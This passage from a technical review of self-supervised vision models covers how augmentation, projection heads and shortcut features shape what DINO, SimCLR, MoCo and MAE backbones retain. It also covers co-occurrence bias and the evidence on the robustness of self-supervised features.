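| DINOv3 with LoRA | – | 45.6 | 16.1 | 29.4 |

Choosing by COCO score would have favoured DINOv3, which scored less than half as much as DINOv2 on the street scenes of Cityscapes. The main problem arose after the regions were proposed. The DINOv3 system proposed a well-fitting region for 52.7% of the true regions in Cityscapes, against 62.9% for DINOv2, but filtering out low-confidence regions cut these figures to 26.7% and 52.7%. CLIP was apparently poor at classifying DINOv3's features, which may explain the low confidence. On ADE20K, CLIP named 28.8% of the matched regions correctly, while a linear probe on the same features named 57.3% correctly.

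This resembles head bias, with information in the features that a fixed head can't use. Nguyen and colleagues repaired it by adding LoRA modules with only 2.7 million weights to DINOv3 and training them on COCO, with no street or railway images. The system then beat the original on Cityscapes and RailSem19. They tested only one DINOv3 model, in one training configuration, so other sizes may behave differently. On ADE20K, where about two thirds of the classes are missing from COCO, adding LoRA lowered DINOv3's score from 21.5, close to the original's 22.5, to 16.0. The adapted version is the better choice for driving scenes, whose classes are mostly in COCO's list, but a user who needs many names from outside that list would do better with unadapted DINOv3 or the original extractor.

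## What augmentation removes from the features

Matching methods reward a network for giving the same output for two altered copies of a photograph. The argument against augmentation is that the features will therefore leave out whatever the alterations change, and tasks that need the missing information will suffer. Training on crops that move and rescale an object may remove the location information a detector needs. Colour distortion may likewise remove the information needed to tell a yellow flower from a white one of the same shape.

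### What the loss rewards

SimSiam shows the reward for sameness most plainly. It trains a small predictor to guess the features $f(v_1)$ of one view from those of another, and the loss is the squared distance between guess and answer. As Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*, point out, the best guess is the average of the features over all the random alterations $\omega$, so the expected loss becomes the variance around that average:

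$$\mathrm{Var}_{\omega}\big(f(v)\big)$$

Suppose one feature of a flower photograph counts petals and is always 5, while another measures hue and is 0.4 or 0.8, depending on the colour distortion. The petal feature adds nothing to the loss. Both hue values are 0.2 from their average of 0.6, which adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the loss, so training pushes the network to shrink or drop the hue feature.

*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation via a Self-Supervised Semantic Bridge* (2026) gives a similar proof for DINO. For a given teacher output, the cross-entropy between teacher and student is lowest when their outputs are equal, so a perfect solution would ignore colour, contrast and style. By the same argument it would also ignore layout, but DINO's patch vectors clearly keep layout, since TokenCut can use them to draw boxes around objects. Real networks do not reach the perfect solution, and the proof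 applies to the output of the projection head, which the loss compares, rather than to the output of the backbone.

Researchers keep colour distortion because two crops of one photograph usually share their colours. Without it, a network could match the crops by colour and learn little else (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*). *Feature Dropout* (2022) questions whether useful invariance fully explains why augmentations help, since recognising birds requires colour and judging the time of day requires brightness.

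### Colour

Lee and colleagues trained SimSiam with a ResNet-18 backbone, varying only the strength of the colour distortion. They then estimated how much information the backbone's features contained about an image's colour histogram (how often each colour occurs in it). Stronger distortion left less colour information, and linear probes became worse at recognising flowers and food.

Ericsson and colleagues looked for the same loss in their fourteen published backbones by inverting the features. They trained a generator until its picture produced nearly the same features as the original photograph, then compared the two pictures. Pictures generated from supervised features had cleaner colours than those from self-supervised features, especially in the red and blue channels. They conjecture that colour-distortion augmentation is responsible, though the backbones also differ in other ways.

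The self-supervised backbones could still recognise flowers despite the poor colour information in their features. A linear probe on the supervised backbone scored 89.9% on the Flowers dataset, and seven of the thirteen self-supervised backbones beat it, with DeepCluster-v2 reaching 94.7%. The supervised baseline is also affected, because supervised training gives every altered copy of a photograph the same label, which teaches the network to ignore the alterations.

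*Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Purushwalkam and Gupta, 2020) found no more colour invariance in self-supervised features than in supervised ones. It measured how consistently individual units respond to an object when only the colour of the light changes. The supervised ResNet-50 scored 99.9 out of 100 and MoCo-v2 scored 99.7. The score uses only the ten most consistent units for each class, so it can't show how much colour information the other units carry.

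Birds are the other standard example, and the evidence is also mixed. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained DINO and CLIP on the same 10 million images with the same architecture. DINO scored lower than CLIP on bird species (43.0% against 52.3%) but higher on flowers (80.7% against 78.7%). DINO also tended to give similar features to images with similar colours, even when CLIP did not. Colour loss is therefore a poor explanation of the gap on birds. More likely explanations are captions that name the species and the coarse grouping that Cole and colleagues suspect in contrastive features.

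### Orientation

Most matching methods flip images horizontally but do not rotate them. Xiao and colleagues added rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees to MoCo's augmentations and pretrained it on 100 ImageNet classes. They then trained linear probes to predict an image's class and its orientation (upright or one of the three rotations). Guessing the orientation would be right 25% of the time.

| Backbone | Which way up (%) | Class (%) |
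| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised | 72.3 | 83.7 |
| MoCo | 61.1 | 81.0 |
| MoCo, each view rotated separately | 43.3 | 79.4 |
| MoCo, both views rotated by the same angle | 45.5 | 78.1 |

Rotating the two views separately lowered orientation accuracy by 18 points, as the argument predicts. In the last row, both views have the same angle, so the loss no longer rewards the network for ignoring orientation, yet orientation accuracy recovered by only about two points. Matching views at different angles therefore can't be the whole cause. The network may also have had little chance to learn which way up things usually are, because it trained on photographs at all four angles.

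Whether losing orientation information matters depends on the class. A flower photographed from above looks much the same at any angle, while an upside-down car is unusual.

### Crops that hold one object

Purushwalkam and Gupta argue that random cropping works because ImageNet photographs usually show one object near the centre, so two crops nearly always show parts of the same object. In a photograph of a living room, one crop may show a sofa and another a refrigerator, and minimising the loss then makes the features for sofas and refrigerators more similar.

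In one test, MoCo-v2 was pretrained on three sets of about 118,000 images. It was then scored by mean average precision on classifying PASCAL VOC photographs, first whole and then cropped to single objects.

| Pretraining images | Whole photographs | Single objects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COCO scenes | 64.4 | 71.9 |
| Objects cut out of COCO scenes | 59.6 | 75.3 |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 62.3 | 73.9 |

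Pretraining on scenes was best for whole photographs, where the surroundings help to identify an object, and worst for isolated objects. This may be because isolated objects look more like the cut-out pretraining images. Purushwalkam and Gupta tested this by having the models tell tables from chairs in whole photographs that contained only one of the two. Pretraining on cut-outs still did better, but by only 1.3 points (74.9 against 73.6), so the similarity of the images probably explains a good part of the original gap.

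Cropping also helps by simulating partly hidden objects. On a test of consistency under occlusion, MoCo-v2 scored 84.2 against 80.9 for the supervised network, but it scored lower when the viewpoint changed, 85.2 against 89.5. Crops of one photograph all show an object from the same side, so Purushwalkam and Gupta trained the network to match regions tracked across video frames, where the viewpoint can change. This raised the single-object score from 70.9 to 75.9 and the viewpoint score from 81.6 to 85.0.

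Studies disagree about how much the one-object assumption matters in practice. *Revisiting Contrastive Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations* (2021) reports that MoCo works well on both object-centred and scene-centred datasets, and that more aggressive cropping lowered transfer performance only slightly. *Object-Aware Cropping for Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) found significant gains in classification, detection and segmentation from cropping around objects instead of anywhere in the scene. Both results can be right, since a method can work acceptably on scenes and still gain from better crops.

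### The discarded projection head

Even if a model's output ignores colour, its backbone features may still encode it. The loss is applied to the output of a projection head that sits on top of the backbone and is discarded after training.

In *Guillotine Regularization*, Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes at successive layers of a ResNet-50 and its projection head. For self-supervised methods, ImageNet accuracy was up to about 30 points higher at the backbone's output than at the end of the head, where the loss applies. To see what the head discards, they rendered scenes with controlled object rotation, floor colour, and lamp colour and position. In a SimCLR network, linear regression recovered these properties most easily from features before the head.

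Some colour information is lost before the head, though. The colour of the lamp was easiest to recover one block before the end of the backbone, and Lee and colleagues also found colour information declining in the backbone's features.

Removing the entire projection head isn't always best. For SimCLR, probes on the backbone's output did best on ImageNet, but probes on the head's first layer did better on EuroSAT's satellite images and on ImageNet with 1% of the labels. Bordes and colleagues attribute this pattern to a mismatch between the pretraining task and the later one. As evidence, they trained SimCLR on pairs of different photographs from the same class instead of two views of one photograph, and the head's last layer then beat the backbone on ImageNet. This version helps diagnose the problem, but it is not self-supervised because it uses labels.

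### What masked prediction keeps

A masked autoencoder (MAE) is trained to rebuild missing pixels, so its features have to retain colour. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) compared eleven frozen vision transformers with a model of how people name colours, based on a survey of 2,496 participants. Each network was shown 330 colours on shaded spheres, to test whether colours that people group together also had similar features. The rank correlation was 0.67 for both MAE models and 0.58 and 0.55 for two sizes of DINOv2. Agreement declined from early to late layers in DINOv2 but not in MAE.

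MAE also did best at encoding the background colour of ordinary photographs, while CLIP and similar models did best on the colour of the main object. Averaging MAE's patch vectors over the whole picture may have helped it encode background colour.

Augmentation can't explain all of these differences. CLIP's original training used random cropping without colour distortion, yet CLIP scored 0.56 and 0.53, about the same as DINOv2. Igali and Shamoi claim only an association with the type of training, because the models also differ in data, size and recipe.

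Features that keep more of the image do worse under linear probing. According to research that Wu and colleagues summarise, masked-image methods learn lower-level spatial statistics, and a linear boundary separates classes less cleanly in their features. A feature that tracks the brightness of the lawn behind a dog is useful for rebuilding the lawn but irrelevant to naming the dog. Fine-tuning can suppress such features, which is consistent with MAE's much better results under fine-tuning than under linear probing.

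### Keeping the information on purpose

Xiao and colleagues proposed LooC, which gives the network several embedding spaces, each with its own projection head. If the augmentations are colour distortion and rotation, one space matches views that differ in both. A second matches views that share a rotation and treats differently rotated copies of the same photograph as negatives, so it has to record orientation. A third does the same for colour. All the heads share one backbone, which therefore has to keep the information that each head uses.

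Lee and colleagues' AugSelf adds a prediction task to the usual loss. A small extra network uses the features of both views to predict how their crop positions and colour settings differ, which it can do only if the features still contain that information.

The table shows linear-probe accuracy (%) for ResNet-50 backbones pretrained on 100 ImageNet classes. LooC here uses both colour and rotation.

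| Remedy | Test | Original method | With the remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LooC on MoCo | 1,010 species | 36.2 | 44.0 |
| LooC on MoCo | 200 bird species | 36.7 | 39.6 |
| LooC on MoCo | flowers, 10 labels per class | 77.3 | 80.8 |
| LooC on MoCo | 100 ImageNet classes | 81.0 | 79.2 |
| AugSelf on SimSiam | flowers | 88.1 | 90.7 |
| AugSelf on SimSiam | food | 61.5 | 65.6 |
| AugSelf on SimSiam | cars | 48.2 | 47.5 |

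Concatenating the outputs of all LooC's spaces raised ImageNet accuracy back to 81.2% and species accuracy to 46.1%, but it also gave the probe a larger input. AugSelf improved MoCo and SimSiam in 20 of 22 comparisons and supervised pretraining in 9 of 11. It also helped where colour seems less important, such as indoor scenes, so it probably does more than restore colour.

An augmentation can improve accuracy under one distribution shift and reduce it under another. Xiao and colleagues trained heads on ordinary photographs and applied them unchanged to ObjectNet and to corrupted images. LooC with rotation raised accuracy on 13 ObjectNet classes from 29.2% to 34.2% but lowered it on corrupted images from 48.2% to 42.7%. LooC with random textures raised accuracy on corrupted images to 51.3% and barely changed it on ObjectNet.

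### How much DINOv2 and DINOv3 still lose

Some recent image generators use frozen DINO features and need a decoder to turn them back into pixels, which provides a new kind of inversion test. *Latent Diffusion Model without Variational Autoencoder* (2025) found that images rebuilt from DINOv3 features alone were noticeably worse in colour and fine detail, and added a second encoder to supply the missing information. *DINO-Tok* (2025) takes fine texture from one of DINO's early layers, which still hold detail that the last layer suppresses.

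Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) measured this loss in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*. Images rebuilt by decoders trained on patch vectors and registers had a typical pixel error of about a tenth of the full brightness range, slightly more for DINOv2 and slightly less for DINOv3. A linear model that predicted an image's average colour from DINOv2's averaged patch vectors accounted for 74% of the variation between images, or 82% when it also received the registers. Average colour is a linear function of the pixels, so a linear model could predict it exactly from the image itself. DINOv2 therefore keeps most, but not all, of this information in a linearly readable form.

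The features also respond to the kinds of colour change that training rewards the network for ignoring. Drexlin and colleagues altered the colour and saturation of a photograph, then swapped only the altered copy's registers into the decoder. The average colour of the rebuilt image moved about halfway towards that of the altered copy.

DINOv2 is also not fully invariant to contrast. In *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025), undoing large contrast changes before classification significantly raised the model's accuracy, which would not have happened if it ignored contrast.

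Training with horizontal flips should make it hard for a model to tell an object from its mirror image, because the training rewards matching the two. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) tested this on DINOv2, DINOv3 and other large models, using objects shown at different rotations, and reports that large vision models can tell the two apart.

None of these tests compares two large DINO models that differ only in their augmentations, so they show what the features keep but not how much of the loss is due to augmentation. The flower benchmark can no longer help measure this, because DINOv3 already classifies nearly all of its images correctly.

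## Shortcuts: backgrounds, typical companions and easy features

Matching methods lose colour information because the loss penalises features that change between two views of an image. A network can also fail to learn a feature that survives every augmentation, because an easier feature has already lowered the loss.

*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng et al., 2024) describes networks trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on the metal tokens in scans from different hospitals. If the token predicts the label, the loss falls whether or not the network uses the lungs. Self-supervised backbones are also vulnerable to shortcuts, even though they train without labels. A contrastive network must pick out the other view of the same photograph, and any feature that both views share and other photographs lack will help.

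### When an easy feature is enough

How much an easy feature helps depends on how many values it can take. Suppose that every ImageNet photograph has a handwritten digit pasted on it, and that a SimCLR network encodes only the digit. In a batch of 256 photographs, about 25 of the other 255 have the same digit. Each photograph appears as two augmented views, so about 51 negatives have the same encoding as the positive. If the temperature is low, the other negatives contribute little to the loss, which is about ln 52, or 3.95. A network that gave every picture the same vector would have a loss of ln 511, or 6.24. Encoding the digit therefore lowers the loss, but also learning what the photograph shows can lower it much further.

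A random 16-bit code in place of the digit has 65,536 possible values. Only about 0.4% of photographs share their code with another in the batch, so a network that encodes only the code has a loss near zero, and training does almost nothing to make it learn about objects.

Chen, Luo and Li (2021) found in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* that a few bits of easy shared information suppressed the features of objects, and could prevent the network from learning them at all. When an image contained several objects, the dominant one suppressed the features of the smaller ones. Researchers call this feature suppression.

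Adding negatives helps only slowly. With 4,096 photographs in the batch, about one in 16 would share its code with another, and every extra bit in the code halves that share. Harder negatives are more effective. If all the photographs in a batch had the same code, the network could reduce the loss only by using other features. But the loss would then not encourage the network to keep the code, which a later task might need. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) found this trade-off in *Can Contrastive Learning Avoid Shortcut Solutions?*, where harder comparisons improved some features at the expense of others that the network had previously represented well.

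All this seems to contradict the MNIST-CIFAR test, in which self-supervised backbones kept information about a photograph paired with a perfectly predictive digit. The difference may be that knowing whether the digit was 0 or 1 was enough to minimise the supervised loss in that test. Minimising a contrastive loss also requires separating the many images that share a digit, so learning about the photograph still helps.

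### Links between groups of images

Counting shared values works for artificial codes, but real backgrounds vary by degrees. A more general account treats images as points in a graph, where the strength of the link between two images is the probability that augmentation produces both from the same photograph. Tight crops of a duck on a lake and a sparrow above the same lake may both show little but water, so images of the two birds are linked through these crops.

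The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset of landbirds and waterbirds shown against land or water. In the training images most landbirds are on land and most waterbirds on water, so the background is a shortcut. Two classes and two backgrounds make four groups, and four numbers describe the links between them:

| | Landbird, land | Landbird, water | Waterbird, land | Waterbird, water |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
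| Landbird, land | $s$ | $c$ | $b$ | $o$ |
| Landbird, water | $c$ | $s$ | $o$ | $b$ |
| Waterbird, land | $b$ | $o$ | $s$ | $c$ |
| Waterbird, water | $o$ | $b$ | $c$ | $s$ |

Here $s$ is the link within a group, $b$ the link between groups that share only a background, $c$ between groups that share only a class, and $o$ between groups that share neither.

*Views Can Be Deceiving* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) estimated these links by training a classifier to tell two groups apart and measuring its error on augmented images. A high error means that augmentation often makes the groups indistinguishable. On Waterbirds, $b$ was 25.3, $c$ was 11.2 and $o$ was 7.8. $s$ can be set to 50, the error of a classifier separating two random halves of one group.

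The spectral contrastive loss, a variant of the usual one, has a solution that can be worked out exactly. The best features are the eigenvectors of the table, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. An eigenvector here is a pattern of pluses and minuses over the four groups, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the links support that pattern:

| Pattern | Eigenvalue | On Waterbirds |
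| --- | --- | --- |
| All four groups alike | $s+b+c+o$ | 94.3 |
| Land against water | $s+b-c-o$ | 56.3 |
| Landbird against waterbird | $s+c-b-o$ | 28.1 |
| Usual pairings against unusual ones | $s+o-b-c$ | 21.3 |

A network with room for three features keeps the top three patterns. Apart from a common scale, the background feature is then 7.5 on land and −7.5 on water, and the class feature is 5.3 for landbirds and −5.3 for waterbirds. The features hold both kinds of information, but the background is the stronger signal. What a linear head does with them depends on its own training images:

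- If the head's training set has only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, both features predict the label. The classifier with the widest margin weights them 7.5 to 5.3. A landbird on water then scores −56.3 + 28.1 = −28.2, so the head calls it a waterbird.
- If the set has all four groups, only the class feature separates the labels, and the head gets every group right.
- If the set has only birds on land, the background feature is constant, so the head again relies on the class feature and also works on water.

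Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) analysed the last case in *Connect, Not Collapse*, with domains such as photographs and sketches instead of land and water. After contrastive pretraining on both domains, a head trained on one can transfer to the other, even though the features still differ between domains. In the bird example, this requires $c$ to be larger than $o$, so that the class pattern outranks the fourth one. If $o$ were larger, the network would instead keep the fourth pattern, which separates the two kinds of bird on land but has the opposite sign on water. A head trained on land would then get every bird on water wrong.

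Using CLIP features, Hamidieh and colleagues found that same-background links were stronger than same-class links on all four datasets they measured. The difference was slight on MetaShift (16.3 against 13.6), which has images of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. Some of the error must come from birds that are hard to tell apart even without augmentation.

They conclude that a head can rely on the background even when all four groups are equally common in pretraining. The worked example is consistent with this only if the head's training images contain the correlation, since the example does not depend on the sizes of the pretraining groups. If the head's training images are balanced, the predicted accuracy is perfect.

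### Worst-group accuracy after biased pretraining

The experiments in *Views Can Be Deceiving* do not support that optimistic prediction. Hamidieh and colleagues pretrained SimSiam from random weights on datasets with a shortcut, then trained a linear head on a balanced subset. The table gives average and worst-group accuracy (%). The fifth column gives worst-group accuracy after a remedy that prunes late layers, averaged over its five best settings, and the last column gives worst-group accuracy for a SimSiam backbone pretrained on ImageNet.

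| Dataset | Class and shortcut | Average | Worst group | With pruning | ImageNet backbone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA | blond hair; gender | 81.9 | 77.5 | 81.8 | 84.4 |
| Coloured MNIST | digit; colour | 82.1 | 80.7 | 77.2 | 86.4 |
| MetaShift | cat or dog; indoors or outdoors | 55.8 | 42.3 | 60.3 | 69.5 |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | object; colour of added lines | 75.1 | 43.4 | 54.6 | – |
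| Waterbirds | bird; background | 50.7 | 48.3 | 51.9 | 79.3 |

The Waterbirds backbone is no better than guessing, even on average. A classifier trained on its features to tell landbirds from waterbirds on the same background was wrong 44.9% of the time. This could be extreme feature suppression, or SimSiam may have learned little from a small dataset. The idealised graph doesn't include either possibility, because it gives the network room for the class feature and has no noise to obscure it. Starting from ImageNet weights raised worst-group accuracy by 31 points, far more than the pruning remedy did.

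Balancing the groups before pretraining, by showing the rare groups more often, did not reliably help. It raised worst-group accuracy by 4.1 points on CelebA and 2.7 on MetaShift, but lowered it by 5.3 on Coloured MNIST and 19.4 on Spurious CIFAR-10. This is at least consistent with the graph account, in which balancing does not change the links between images.

The pruning remedy augments the network instead of the image. One view goes through the normal backbone and the other through a copy whose smallest late-layer weights are set to zero, and training matches the two outputs. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that pruning mostly damages the features of rare kinds of image, which raises their loss and so gives them more weight. The remedy helped on four of the five datasets. The paper's headline figures are higher because they come from the best setting, and at least one is wrong. For MetaShift,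 the paper gives a worst-group accuracy of 79.6% and an average of 70.1%, but a model's worst-group accuracy cannot exceed its average.

Hamidieh and colleagues also tested SimSiam on 15 ImageNet classes with strong background cues. Its accuracy was 79.5% on the original photographs and 53.5% when a grey box hid the object, where guessing would give about 7%. With the heaviest pruning, the two scores fell to 68.4% and 42.4%. They interpret the lower second score as less reliance on the background, but the gap between the scores stayed at 26 points. The pruned network seems to have become worse at the task without becoming less dependent on the background.

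The classification head caused part of the low worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, penalising the head's weights raised worst-group accuracy from 66.1% to 77.5%, a larger gain than from pruning the backbone.

### Sampling the slow examples

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling*, look for images that break the shortcut without knowing what the shortcut is. In their main test, each CIFAR-10 class has its own type of corruption, such as noise, which appears in between 95% and 99.5% of its images. The rest have a random type. During SimCLR pretraining, the features of an image's two views became similar faster for images with their class's usual corruption than for images with a different one.

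Their method therefore tracks each image's similarity score $s_i$, smoothed over epochs, and samples slow images more often. The sampling weight is

$$h(s_i) = \max\big(0,\; s^* - \gamma\,(s_i - s^*)\big)$$

where $s^*$ is a low percentile of all the scores and $\gamma$ sets how sharply the weights differ. With $s^* = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 2$, an image with a score of 0.5 has a weight of 0.8, one with 0.8 has a weight of 0.2, and one above 0.9 drops out until its score falls. So the first image appears four times as often as the second.

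The table gives accuracy (%) on test images with random corruptions, without and with the new sampling. The heads and backbones were trained on the same biased images.

| Method | 95% follow the pattern | 99.5% follow the pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SimCLR | 44.1 → 48.0 | 23.0 → 24.2 |
| Barlow Twins | 47.8 → 51.5 | 22.1 → 25.1 |
| SimSiam | 21.2 → 24.0 | 13.5 → 14.7 |
| DINO | 52.8 → 54.7 | 30.3 → 32.9 |

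Every method gained between 1 and 4 points at every bias level. These gains are small compared with the roughly 21 points SimCLR loses when the bias rises from 95% to 99.5%. Feature suppression also occurs in SimSiam and DINO, which don't use negatives. Masked autoencoders also showed the difference in learning speed, and blond men in CelebA were among the images they learned more slowly.

On real data, sampling slowly learned images more often raised recall for blond hair among men from 37.2% to 38.9%. For patients over 90 in a chest X-ray collection, it raised recall of "no findings" from 31.6% to 34.8%. However, an image may be learned slowly for reasons unrelated to a shortcut, for instance because two crops of a cluttered scene show different things. Sampling such an image more often has no obvious benefit.

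### Batches in which the background is no clue

Qiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning*, treat each training batch as a small classification task. Every photograph is its own class, one view is the label, and the network must match the other view to it. A hidden factor such as background or style may correlate with the label within a batch, and the correlation can change from batch to batch. They prove that if the hidden factor is independent of the label in every batch, the best model for such batches also has the lowest worst-case risk over a family of possible correlations.

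To build such batches, they first train a variational autoencoder, a network that infers hidden variables from data, to estimate the hidden factor for each pair of views. They use this estimate to compute a propensity score, the probability of each label given the hidden factor. A batch starts with one random pair and adds the pairs whose scores are closest to it. In a set like Waterbirds, this would roughly mean batches of birds with similar backgrounds, so that the model can't use the background to tell them apart, an effect similar to that of hard negatives.

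The proof needs strong assumptions. The hidden factor must contain nothing that a later task needs, which is false of backgrounds if the task is to recognise scenes. It must also be possible to recover both the label view and the hidden factor from the other view, but a crop that shows only water doesn't reveal which bird was in the photograph. The correlation must have a particular mathematical form (an exponential family), and the scores in a batch must match exactly, which real batches can only approximate. By the paper's estimate, the computation needed for matching grows with the square of the dataset's size, which would be a serious obstacle for a set of a billion images.

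With this sampling, linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet rose from 70.5% to 73.7% for SimCLR and from 73.9% to 76.0% for DINO. Qiang and colleagues also report gains in detection, few-shot classification and training on few labels. (Two of the few-label results look swapped. As printed, BYOL loses 8 points and MoCo gains 14, but exchanging the rows gives each a gain of about 2.7.) These improvements show that the batches are better for training, but not that fewer shortcuts are the reason, because no benchmark in the main experiments has a group in which a shortcut is reversed.

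### Objects without their usual companions

The controlled tests use small datasets and mostly older methods. *Stranger Things* (November 2026) asks whether large modern models still rely on the company an object keeps. It measures how typical a pair of classes is with normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j)=\frac{\ln\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\ln p(i,j)}$$

Here $p(i)$ is the share of COCO's training images that contain class $i$, and $p(i,j)$ the share that contain both. Suppose toasters appear in 1% of images and microwaves in 2%. If they were unrelated, 0.02% of images would contain both. If the true figure is 0.2%, the score is 2.30/6.21, or 0.37. If it is 0.002%, the score is −2.30/10.82, or −0.21.

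For each class, the researchers compared validation photographs showing it with its most typical companions and photographs showing it with its least typical ones. Every type of model scored lower with the least typical companions. The gap ranged from 5.4 points for Co-DINO, a detector unrelated to the self-supervised DINO, to 11.0 for OpenCLIP. It was 8.6 points for a linear probe on a DINOv3 model with 86 million weights. The models' scores use different measures, so ranking the families by gap is not very informative.

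Photographs with unusual pairs may also be harder in other ways, for example because the object is small. The researchers therefore generated STRANGE-Bench, which has 5,523 realistic scenes with controlled combinations of objects, including pairs that never appear together in COCO. Typical and unusual scenes with the same number of companions have objects of similar size in similar positions. The DINOv3 probe had an average F1 score of 63.5 on typical scenes and 39.6 on unusual ones, a gap of 23.9 points. The gap was 10.8 points with no companions, when only the background differed, and 37.2 points with four.

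Unusual companions affected people only slightly. On an earlier version of the benchmark, raters who listed everything they saw named the main object in 98.3% of scenes where it was alone and 97.3% of scenes where it appeared with objects it never appears with in COCO. A fine-tuned DINOv3 fell from 98.0% to 67.0% on the same scenes. Since people could still recognise the objects, poor rendering is unlikely to explain the model's drop.

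With backbones of the same size, the probe's gap grew with each generation of DINO, from 19.3 points for the original to 21.5 for DINOv2 and 23.9 for DINOv3. *Stranger Things* attributes the increase to more pretraining data, but the training methods also changed between generations. Among DINOv3 models, the gap was 28.1 points for a small network and 19.8 for a much larger one.

### Is the gap in the head or the backbone?

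The probe's head learned from COCO photographs, in which most objects appear with their usual companions. As in the Waterbirds example, such a head could rely on the companions even if the features describe the object well. The researchers tested this by pasting extra objects into the head's training images. They chose the pasted classes at random in one version and favoured unusual companions in the other, with a probability proportional to $e^{3.5A}$, where $A = (1-\mathrm{NPMI})/2$ and $A = 1$ for pairs that never occur together. A class that never appears with the main object is then about eight times as likely to be pasted as one with an NPMI of 0.2.

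The table gives the typical-minus-unusual gap in F1 points for the DINOv3 model.

| Weights trained | Test images | Ordinary training images | Random pasting | Unusual companions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head only | generated scenes | 23.9 | 8.1 | 6.0 |
| Whole network | generated scenes | 22.2 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Head only | COCO photographs | 8.6 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Whole network | COCO photographs | 5.5 | 4.1 | 3.9 |

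On generated scenes, training the head on better images removed about three quarters of the gap with the backbone unchanged. Most of the gap therefore comes from the head and is another form of Shi and colleagues' head bias. Fine-tuning the whole network on ordinary images hardly narrowed the gap, so updating the backbone is not enough without images that break the pattern.

The last 6 points are harder to attribute. *Stranger Things* suggests that the frozen features themselves contain the co-occurrence pattern. Fine-tuning with pasting removed the rest, which fits this explanation. The growth from DINO to DINOv3 is weaker evidence, because those probes had ordinary heads, which account for most of the gap. Repeating the comparison with paste-trained heads would be a better test of the features. In Hamidieh and colleagues' experiments, a balanced head was not enough, but those backbones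 were trained on small biased datasets instead of 1.7 billion images.

Nearly all the improvement came from pasting itself, since favouring unusual companions added 2.1 points when only the head was trained and 0.1 after fine-tuning. The improvement was much smaller on real photographs from Objects365, where fine-tuning with unusual companions narrowed the gap only from 7.9 to 7.7 points. Some of the remaining gap may be ordinary difficulty, but the near-zero gap on generated scenes doesn't carry over to photographs. Training only the head on pasted images also lowered its overall COCO score from 74.6 to 73.0.

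Deleting the companions helped much less than varying them. When the researchers painted out the second object in training photographs that contained exactly two classes, the fine-tuned model's gap on generated scenes shrank only from 20.0 to 18.2, and its score on never-seen pairs fell from 67.2 to 65.8. Training on lone objects still gives a network no practice at recognising an object next to an unusual companion.

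## Training objective or training data: what makes features robust

The gap between typical and unusual scenes grows from DINO to DINOv3, and either the training method or the training images could be the cause. The same is true of most differences in how well self-supervised features hold up under distribution shift. One explanation is that training without labels produces robust features. The other is that a backbone handles drawings and odd angles if its pretraining set was varied enough.

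### The argument for training without labels

Supervised training rewards a network only for features that help predict the label, so the network may drop everything else. A self-supervised network learns to tell one photograph from thousands of others or to reconstruct its hidden parts. These tasks take more kinds of information, so the network should keep more. If a distribution shift makes the usual cue for a label useless, some of the extra information may still predict it.

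The evidence is mixed on whether supervised networks discard information that self-supervised networks keep. Shi and colleagues' supervised backbones ignored the photograph when the digit beside it predicted the label perfectly, but in a similar test a few counterexamples were enough to make supervised networks learn both cues. Self-supervised networks also lose information, either because augmentation changes it or because they learn an easier feature instead.

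*Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) measures directly how much variety the features keep. For features $f$ scaled to length one and pairs of images $x_0, x_1$ drawn at random, it defines uniformity as

$$U = -\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-2\lVert f(x_0)-f(x_1)\rVert^2}\right]$$

$U$ is 0 if every image has the same features, and 4 if the features of any two images are at right angles. When the researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, the features within each class bunched together during supervised training and spread out during MoCo-v2 training. Across all classes, $U$ ended above 2.5 for MoCo-v2 and between 1.25 and 2.2 for the supervised networks.

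They then added a small reward for spread to the supervised loss. The table gives nearest-neighbour accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 images, clean and damaged.

| Supervised training | Clean | Darkened | Pixels shuffled within patches | Patches shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual loss | 94.2 | 72.9 | 37.9 | 39.7 |
| Spread rewarded | 94.2 | 74.5 | 42.2 | 44.3 |
| Spread penalised | 94.6 | 71.5 | 36.2 | 37.9 |

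This is decent evidence that variety within a class helps on damaged images, but weaker evidence for dropping labels, because the improved network still used labels in training.

### Damage after pretraining, and before it

The same study compared published backbones, all pretrained on clean ImageNet images. It applied one fixed change to each new dataset, so the shift is mainly relative to the pretraining set. Some changes altered brightness, so that a pixel with a value of 64 out of 255 became 193 or 0. Others shuffled the patches of every image, or the pixels inside each patch, in one fixed order. The score is the relative drop, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as 25%.

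On average over five datasets, two supervised ResNet-50s lost 39.8% and 40.7% of their accuracy, while nine self-supervised ones lost between 32.8% and 36.5%. Differences in clean accuracy don't explain this, since DeepCluster-v2 lost 36.0% although its ImageNet accuracy was within a point of both supervised networks. Most of the self-supervised networks' advantage came from the car and aircraft datasets. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, SimCLR-v2 lost about as much as the better of the two supervised networks.

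Results for vision transformers are less clear. The table gives the average relative drop (%).

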